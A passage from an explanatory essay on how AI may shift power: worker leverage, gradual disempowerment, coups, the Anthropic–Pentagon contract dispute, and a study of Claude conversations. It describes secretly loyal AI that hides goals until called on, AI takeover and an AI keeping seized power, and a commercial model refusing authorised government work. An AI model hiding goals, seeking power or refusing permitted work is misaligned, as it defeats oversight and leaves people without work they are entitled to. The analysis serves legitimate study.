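This advantage lasts only until AI can do the remaining steps too. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that continues, the company will depend on fewer people, and it can choose them for their loyalty or pay them enough to keep them. Researchers on AI-enabled coups similarly worry that AI could reduce the need for soldiers and officials, whose refusal to obey can stop a coup.

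The 26% does not measure how many researchers Anthropic could do without, because a person who supervises Claude may be just as necessary as one who does the work herself. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if those models overrated their own contribution.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier attempt to measure the same trend, a staff survey in the risk report that Anthropic published in February. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because, among other problems, the sample was small and people tend to judge such things badly. METR also thought that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that nearly all evidence on the subject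 depends on what companies choose to release. An employer may therefore know much better than its staff how much longer it will need them.

### Whose interests the workers represent

Screenwriters and AI researchers are a small and unusual group that the public did not choose. The Guild's rules protect screenwriters' fees but do nothing for translators or illustrators whom AI replaces. AI researchers often own shares in their companies, and a slowdown might help those companies keep their lead, as critics of an AI freeze have argued.

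Galbraith thought that countervailing power would stop protecting the public during inflation, because a company could give its workers what they wanted and pass the cost on to customers. An AI company could similarly give its researchers more computing power or a bigger safety team without reducing the risk to everyone else.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. Such an assembly would have a stronger claim to decide than workers do. But it cannot stop work, and it would need people inside the companies to tell it what was happening. Workers can be a useful check without being good representatives, just as a newspaper that mainly wants to sell more copies can still expose a corrupt minister.

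It makes sense to trust AI company staff more when they give up or risk something to make their demands. The Google employees who resigned over Project Maven gave up well-paid jobs, and former OpenAI staff who criticised the company risked their shares. Employees risk very little by signing a letter that their own chief executive has signed. The signatories may well be right about the danger, but it will be unclear whether they could restrain their employers until they ask for something those employers do not want to give.

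The objection is harder to answer for people with less leverage. Kenyan labellers helped make ChatGPT usable and had at least as good reasons to want a say as any researcher, but they could not get one in the same way because their employer could replace them. A system that relies on workers to limit AI will tend to protect those who already have the most bargaining power.

### The six questions for screenwriters and AI company staff

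1. Who gains control? Screenwriters gained some control over how studios use AI with their work. AI company staff have gained influence over public debate and, in Google's case, over one contract.
2. Over whom? Studios and AI companies. In both industries the workers were trying to limit a power that AI might otherwise give their employers.
3. By what means? The writers withheld their work and then relied on a contract. AI company staff have used publicity, resignations and, since 2026, some legal protection for warnings.
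4. How much, compared with no AI? The writers' rules mostly preserve the pay and credit they would have had without AI. The meetings at which studios discuss their use of AI can be confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the rules have changed.
5. Can those affected refuse or contest it? A screenwriter can refuse to write with ChatGPT, and the Guild can enforce the contract. It cannot veto a licence to train AI on her scripts. An AI researcher can resign or speak out, but has no vote on what the company builds.
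6. Can it be reversed? The writers' contract expires in 2030, and by then studios may need writers less. Google's promise about weapons lasted less than seven years.

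## Job loss and gradual disempowerment

A strike by screenwriters would lose most of its force if AI could write the scripts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly everyone could lose influence in a similar way. This could happen simply because companies, governments and consumers kept choosing AI over people for ordinary reasons such as price and speed, even if no AI system seized power or wanted it. Kulveit and his co-authors think the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

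### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because they could not function without people. A café needs farmers, drivers and baristas, and most of its customers can afford coffee only because they earn money from their own work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Even some autocracies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. Culture has a cruder safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them.

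AI could remove the need for human work. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI can eventually do nearly all mental work, workers may have no other tasks to move to. Anyone who held back from replacing people with AI would then be at a competitive disadvantage. A company that wanted a person to approve every decision would lose business to a faster rival, and a country that kept people in charge of its defence might fear falling behind its enemies. Students would have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, so employers would have fewer skilled people to choose from.

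In culture, AI systems could keep spreading an ideology after it had ruined the people who believed in it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example: Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models can now reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting.

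The last part of the argument is that if people lost influence in one system, they would find it harder to repair the others. People usually expect the state to restrain companies and voters to restrain the state. But a company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

These steps need different kinds of support:

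| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures served people partly because they needed them | Historical |
| AI will do most of the work for which they needed people | Forecast |
| Competition will reward those who replace people | Forecast |
| Institutions that no longer need people will serve them less | Forecast, based on the historical claim |
| Losses in one system will weaken correction in the others | Forecast, with historical examples |
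| People who cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes are disempowered | Definition |
| A permanent loss of this kind is an existential catastrophe | Definition |

Whether the forecasts in the table amount to a catastrophe depends on how catastrophe is defined. In the milder scenario, people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, and Kulveit and colleagues count even that as an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who cares only about living standards could accept every forecast and see no catastrophe.

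Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, for instance by striking, emigrating or refusing to pay. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, yet denied them almost every right. Even in the past, then, counting jobs would have been a poor way to measure influence. This qualifies the historical claim, but the argument still holds because people whom nobody needs have nothing to withhold.

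### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. Many countries rich in natural resources have poor and badly governed populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government funded by oil revenue doesn't need productive citizens, so it gains little by paying for schools or honest courts. Drago and Laine expect AI to give companies and states the same incentive to neglect people. They think the effect could be stronger with AI, because oil runs out and workers still have to extract it.

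They worry mostly about the people who will own AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think power could also pass to the AI systems themselves. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a similar breakdown of democracy but calls it a tail risk, an extreme but unlikely outcome. He thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil yet is one of the world's richest and best-governed countries. Its national fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine answer that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

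If the analogy holds, that finding should reassure today's rich democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before the new revenue arrived. But Norway is an incomplete test. It shows that a democracy can cope with a large income its citizens did not earn, but only while their work still has value. Norway's government still got most of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still taught the children, staffed the police and could have shut the country down with a general strike.

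Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better test of what happens without democracy. Both had oil and gas revenue of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. By 2010, child mortality in Oman had fallen to 9 per thousand births, from 159 in 1971, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which leads rulers who fear it to share the money.

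So people can have leverage over a government that doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove the threat of revolt too. The finding that face recognition reduced unrest in Chinese prefectures gives this reply some support.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects to *The Intelligence Curse* that countries such as Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for anyone to credit the outcome to institutions. AI also differs from oil in who gets the money. The owner of an oil field can sell at the world price for decades, but an AI company may have to cut its prices whenever a rival releases a better model. The profits might then go to its customers. The customers' former employees would still be out of work, so the oil analogy is more useful for asking whom a government needs than for predicting who will be rich.

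### Young workers in exposed jobs

So far, the evidence that AI is replacing people comes mostly from the start of careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers each month. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over the tasks involved. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore at

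0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

of the level it would have reached if it had kept pace, a gap of 19%. It would be wrong to conclude that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and employers mostly cut back on hiring rather than dismissing people. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

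Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have some reasons to suspect AI. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has kept growing. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do the tasks themselves. But the gap shrinks after accounting for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had also begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. They therefore present the 19% as a description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

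*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that working from home is a better explanation. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach at a distance, so a company with remote staff may prefer experienced workers. Researchers can easily mistake one cause for the other because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. For example, financial analysts can work from home and use AI in their work, while carpenters can do little of either.

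Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they looked at AI alone, the junior share of new hires fell by around five percentage points more in jobs highly exposed to AI than in jobs with little exposure. Remote work alone gave a similar result. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became statistically undetectable. They also found that companies that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring away from juniors, compared with similar companies.

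The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of new hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

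However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for remote work, and there is no obvious reason why remote work would do more damage in jobs where AI replaces tasks. The two teams also measured different things. Lambert and Schindler studied the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson's team counted young people in work up to June 2026. Both could be right if remote work started the decline and AI has prolonged it. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), Brynjolfsson's team accepted in February that AI's effects may not have become meaningful until 2024. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work and AI are more closely linked, because remote work broke office jobs into separate digital tasks that AI could then take over.

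### Graduate unemployment and the labour share

Unemployment figures show no sign of mass replacement. The rate for recent American graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), and 42% were underemployed, which generally means working in a job that doesn't require a degree. The job market for graduates is poor but has not collapsed, and employers surveyed in the spring planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026.

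The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years both among young graduates and among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though it could still be hurting graduates while something else hurts everyone.

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. They wrote that it had stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. Barr reported a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, but his figure may come from a series that defines workers' income differently, so the gap between the two figures does not show that the share has fallen since 2025. The decline he described also began long before ChatGPT.

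Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 150 and total wages grow from 60 to 78, workers earn 30% more, but their share falls from 60% to 52%. Kulveit and colleagues would call a continued fall in that share relative disempowerment.

### Why jobs and wages do not measure leverage

Suppose two countries each lose a tenth of their jobs to AI. In the first, people still run the ports and power stations and could bring the country to a halt by striking. In the second, software runs them. Employment and the labour share could be the same in both countries, but the second government would have much less to fear from a strike.

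People can also gain political influence while losing income or job opportunities. After an election, a government might give unions more rights in the same year that a recession cuts wages. A young person who cannot find work as a programmer may become a nurse, and a walkout by nurses would put more pressure on ministers than anything she could have done at a software company.

To measure political leverage, researchers would have to find out what happens when people refuse to cooperate, and whether governments that depend less on their citizens respond less to them. None of the studies of young workers measures either of these things. They test whether AI has begun to replace people, which is a premise of the argument, but they provide no evidence about whether institutions treat people worse as a result.

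### Ownership, votes and AI delegates

People might live on shares instead of wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats mainly owned land, while shareholders in AI companies would own the new source of wealth. More practically, many people own few shares or none, and shareholders depend on the state to enforce their claim to the profits.

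Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that votes can give people power even when their work doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws. Votes also need protection from a government that would rather ignore them. At present, officials could refuse to serve such a government, and workers could shut down the economy. Pensioners no longer provide much of this protection, but they benefit from it, and their votes would count for less if nobody provided it.

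States could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, much as Norway has saved its oil money for its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. A citizen who pays £8,000 a year in tax has something the government wants, but if she instead paid nothing and received £20,000 a year, she would depend on the government. She would be dominated in Pettit's sense if the government could stop the payments at will. A law that guaranteed everyone the same amount would make the payments harder to use as a threat, but only as long as the government obeyed it. The objection shows that redistribution should be designed carefully, but it hardly justifies leaving people without an income.

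AI systems that do what people want could also represent them. A person's AI delegate might read every bill before parliament and warn her about clauses that would hurt her. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposals, but deny that aligning each system with its user would be enough. Every company's AI could help that company beat its rivals, as intended, and the combined result could still be an economy that nobody wanted. A delegate also has little to bargain with if the person it represents has nothing to offer or withhold. A delegate would be most useful while people still have votes and jobs that count, because it could help them act together.

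### Whether anyone can test the argument

If disempowerment takes decades, people may have time to notice it and respond, as they have with other technologies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would have to respond through the same governments, markets and media they were losing control of. This answer assumes that people lose influence faster than they respond, which is possible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate either speed.

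*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a simulation in which people's ability to govern themselves falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if governments add safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly a real institution loses its ability to act without AI.

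The argument is also hard to refute with current data. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of two economists, in which wages rise as automation advances and collapse shortly before it is complete. Falling wages would make the argument look stronger, but because it is also consistent with rising wages, wage data cannot test it until late in the process. The proposed indicators, which include how many large corporate decisions AI makes, would give some earlier warning.

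The historical step is easier to test now, because researchers could study what governments did when they began to need fewer soldiers or taxpayers for reasons unrelated to AI. If public services and civil rights usually survived, the forecast would lose much of its support. The mixed record of oil states fits a weaker version of the claim, in which governments that need people less are freer to neglect them, but whether they do depends on elections, courts and the fear of revolt.

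### The six questions for gradual disempowerment

1. Who gains control? For Drago and Laine, the companies and states that own AI. For Kulveit and colleagues, it could be AI systems, or nobody, if competition forces everyone's hand.
2. Over whom? Most people, because they depend on work for their income. Young office workers may be among the first to lose jobs, but that doesn't yet mean anyone has gained power over them.
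3. By what means? Companies and governments stop needing people's work, taxes and service, so people can no longer gain much by withholding them.
4. How much, compared with no AI? Nobody knows. The 19% gap is in employment, and remote work may explain part of it.
5. Can those affected refuse or contest it? They can still vote, strike and choose what to buy. One person who refuses to use AI changes very little, and a company or country that refuses may fall behind.
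6. Can it be reversed? Employers can start hiring juniors again. It would be much harder to put people back in charge once few of them had the skills, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

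## A small group seizing power with AI, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Kulveit and colleagues fear that most people could lose influence without anyone intending it, but a few people could also take power deliberately. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, where lawmakers voted within hours to lift it. The Constitutional Court later credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

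Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might seize a country with almost no human help. They mean AI that beats the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can run robots in place of soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote.

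### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Suppose a general needs 20 officers to join a coup, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. If autonomous weapons let him succeed with one accomplice, the chance is 80%. Real officers do not decide independently, because people tend to join the side they expect to win, and plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. But a plan that needs fewer people still gives fewer people the chance to stop it.

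Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize power. One is that AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. Engineers might train a military system to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. A president who is commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask for the system's obedience, and the threat of war is a reason to deploy it quickly, so the army could buy it without anyone planning a coup.

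AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone, doing their official jobs well until that person calls on them. The person most likely to build in such a loyalty would be an executive at a leading AI company, after AI had replaced the engineers who might have noticed. If those systems then built their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems used by the armed forces. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it, though Forethought described such deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. Whether it stays easy to discover depends on how good the auditors' own AI is and how much the company lets them see.

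The remaining danger is exclusive access to AI, which could arise even if no government hands its army to AI. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI made research much faster, a few months' head start could become an enormous lead, and owning a large share of the world's chips would help the leader keep it. The company's executives and a few officials might keep the unrestricted version for themselves. They could use it to break into military systems, or an elected leader could use it to win elections, find legal loopholes and remove the checks on his power one at a time.

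The historical part of the argument is well founded. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. The rest is reasoning about machines that nobody has built, illustrated with invented scenarios, and the three researchers do not estimate how likely a small group is to seize power with AI.

### Rules for an army that obeys

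Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could guard against this by giving each officer a small group of machines, so that a plotter would again have to persuade many people, or by requiring several officials to approve a large operation. It should also buy AI from several suppliers, so that one corrupted system could not take over everything.

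Executives can ignore rules they wrote themselves, so Davidson and his co-authors want companies to log how staff use their most capable models, divide model development between teams, and let outside auditors search the models for hidden goals. They also want companies to tell legislators and regulators what their models can do, including unreleased ones, and want opposition parties as well as the government to receive powerful strategic advice from AI.

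The researchers acknowledge that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they expect that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Some safeguards also can't be removed without another party's consent. The researchers think contracts between AI companies and governments are especially promising because each side could veto a dangerous use.

### The same steps in an AI takeover

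In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals of their own come to hold decisive power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for this danger into six claims in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability that each would hold by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones did. An AI-enabled coup needs some of the same claims:

| Carlsmith's claim | His estimate | Does a coup need it? |
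|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms them at important tasks | 65% | Yes |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Yes |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power against their wishes than to build a flawed version they would still want to use | 40% | No, and reliably obedient AI would make a coup easier |
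| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause great damage | 65% | No, because a person supplies the ambition |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | No, since one country may be enough |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Carlsmith multiplied the six numbers to get a risk of about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The six numbers are one careful person's judgements, and changing a few of them changes the result a great deal.

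When Davidson announced the coup report, he wrote that the two dangers have similar threat models. In both, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for itself or for a small group that controls it. The AI would need much the same abilities in both cases, and an auditor looking for hidden goals might find either kind.

The remedies overlap less than this comparison suggests. If researchers learned to make AI do exactly what its owner wants, an AI takeover would become less likely, but people plotting to seize power could rely more on their AI. A single government project might reduce the risk of AI takeover because it would not have to race anyone. But it would also put the best AI under one chain of command, and Forethought advises against it unless other risks make it necessary.

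### Whether the AI would hand over the country

An AI system able to seize control of a country might not hand that control to the person who asked for it. Davidson and his co-authors agree, and say such a coup could succeed for a while before the AI took power for itself. This makes it less certain who would rule afterwards, but it is little comfort to people outside the plot. The danger of losing power to the AI would prevent coups only if plotters took it seriously, and people who attempt coups already risk prison or death.

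Other people would also have AI, and if several companies and government bodies had equally good systems, they could expose a plot or defend against it. Forethought concedes that the danger is much greater when one developer is far ahead. Open models lag only a short time behind the leading ones, but this is reassuring only if AI does not greatly speed up its own development, and nobody knows whether it will.

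Safeguards could also obstruct a legitimate government. Suppose an armed militia attacks parliament and an elected president lawfully orders the army to stop it. A machine with a fixed rule against firing on citizens would not help. Davidson and his co-authors tentatively suggest such a rule and would leave the job to human soldiers, which works only while the country still has enough of them. If the machines could judge which orders are lawful, someone with clever legal arguments might persuade them to support a coup. If they deferred to a committee, the committee could use them to seize power. The researchers have no complete solution, and recommend testing the rules on as many difficult cases as possible. They also acknowledge that an ambitious leader will find it easier to abolish rules that make AI much less useful.

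### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic tried to limit the U.S. government's use of AI by contract. It objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that kill without a human decision. Both could help someone carry out a coup, though nobody was accused of planning one. The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

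American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions, because once Claude was running on the department's systems, the company could not see the department's requests, alter the model or switch it off.

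That autumn the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy records about millions of people and use AI to read them, when it could never have employed enough analysts to do so.

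In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Amodei is a competitor and did not negotiate the deal, so his opinion is weak evidence about what OpenAI agreed to.

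### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

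Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave six months to departments that needed time to replace them. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. For example, a firm that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude for its accounts.

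Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic and had written the risk assessment, wrote in an email to the company that "we are very close here". Several agencies had already blocked Claude, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The company estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

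### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in California covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and in her view a supplier does neither by openly insisting on its terms.

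The government's evidence was thin. It gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

The court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation, weighing what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that a future model would refuse work the department considered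 authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges' view that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the other law, but they rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

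The majority's point about training was reasonable, because a developer can make a model refuse a task whatever the contract permits. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But other developers also train their models to refuse things, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government could answer that a supplier that accepts all lawful uses has less reason to build in a refusal. That would justify testing Claude closely or buying something else, but it would hardly justify making a boot supplier give up Claude, and the government did not defend that part of Hegseth's order in court.

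By late November the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling still protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and contractors' dealings with the company outside their Pentagon work. Anthropic had asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are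 limited evidence for that forecast without knowing how often the court refused to rehear such cases.

### A company's veto or a lost sale

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him as they can a president. Thayer (2026) makes a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the armed forces face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander having to phone a company during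 an attack best illustrates the government's problem, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond these terms.

A company could also set worse limits than Anthropic's. It might refuse to let the army use its AI to defend an ally whose politics its owners disliked, and people who welcome Anthropic's limits would then want the government to make the final decision. Lazar's objection to Google and Apple deciding for everybody on contact tracing would apply here too.

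Anthropic, however, was deciding only what it would sell, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government was free to accept, as Lin stressed. Companies can ordinarily decline business, but the government tried to cut Anthropic off from customers who had no part in the dispute. Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations warned the Washington court that companies cannot commit to safety if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

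Anthropic's refusal would amount to a veto over policy if Claude were the only model good enough for a military task, but if three rivals will do the same task, Anthropic only loses a sale. Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers therefore weakens his complaint about a veto. It also weakens the hope that contracts will prevent a coup, because a leader who wanted AI for domestic surveillance could buy it from another company, just as the Pentagon found another supplier for Project Maven.

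Legislation would settle the question better than a contract, because a law against both uses would bind every supplier and every president and would be passed by elected representatives. But Forethought notes that laws are harder to establish than company policies, and a contract may be the only limit until Congress acts. The dispute showed that a company can keep such a limit under heavy pressure when courts protect it. As of November, Anthropic still had both restrictions but had lost most of its influence over what the Pentagon does with AI.

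### The six questions for the coup and the contract dispute

| | AI-enabled coup | Pentagon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains control? | A head of state, a few officers or the head of an AI company. It could end up being the AI itself. | Anthropic sought control over two uses of Claude. The government gained some over its suppliers. |
| Over whom? | Everyone in the country, including the people who helped. | The Pentagon on one side, Anthropic and other contractors on the other. Americans whom the government might watch were not a party. |
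| By what means? | AI replaces people who could refuse, or gives a few people abilities nobody else has. | Anthropic withheld permission. The government cancelled business and threatened the company's other customers. |
| How much, compared with no AI? | Nobody has estimated it. Coups are an old danger, but they have needed many more people. | Governments have long argued with arms makers over terms. A model that can refuse tasks is new, and so is surveillance that needs few analysts. |
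| Can those affected refuse or contest it? | Strikes and disobedience might fail if AI did the strikers' work. | Anthropic refused and sued, with mixed results. The Pentagon can use other suppliers. |
| Can it be reversed? | Possibly not, if AI kept the new rulers in power. | Yes. A court, Congress or a later government could undo it. |

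## Measuring lost control in chatbot use and in formal models

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a government may do with Claude. People also ask Claude what to write to their partners and whether their colleagues are conspiring against them, and they may lose some control over their own lives if they rely on the answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website. Other researchers have tried to define power precisely enough to calculate it, mostly in simple models that don't involve real people.

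### What the Claude study counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are wrong, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting the economy first when she cares more about the trees. She might also ask it to write her comment on the plan, then submit the comment even though it misrepresents her position.

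The definition leaves out how much a person can do. A prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her own values counts as empowered, which Pettit would find odd. A worker who loses her job to AI may also see her position clearly. The definition is closer to Lukes's view of power and has the same difficulty, since a transcript rarely shows what someone would have valued without the chatbot's influence.

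For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. In their comparison, a doctor could take over a patient's decisions because she knows more and controls the prescriptions, but a good doctor does what the patient would consider best. Similarly, someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband could let its answer replace her own judgement, and the researchers usually cannot tell whether she did.

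### Claude as the judge of Claude

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for reality distortion was severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. Opus also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority.

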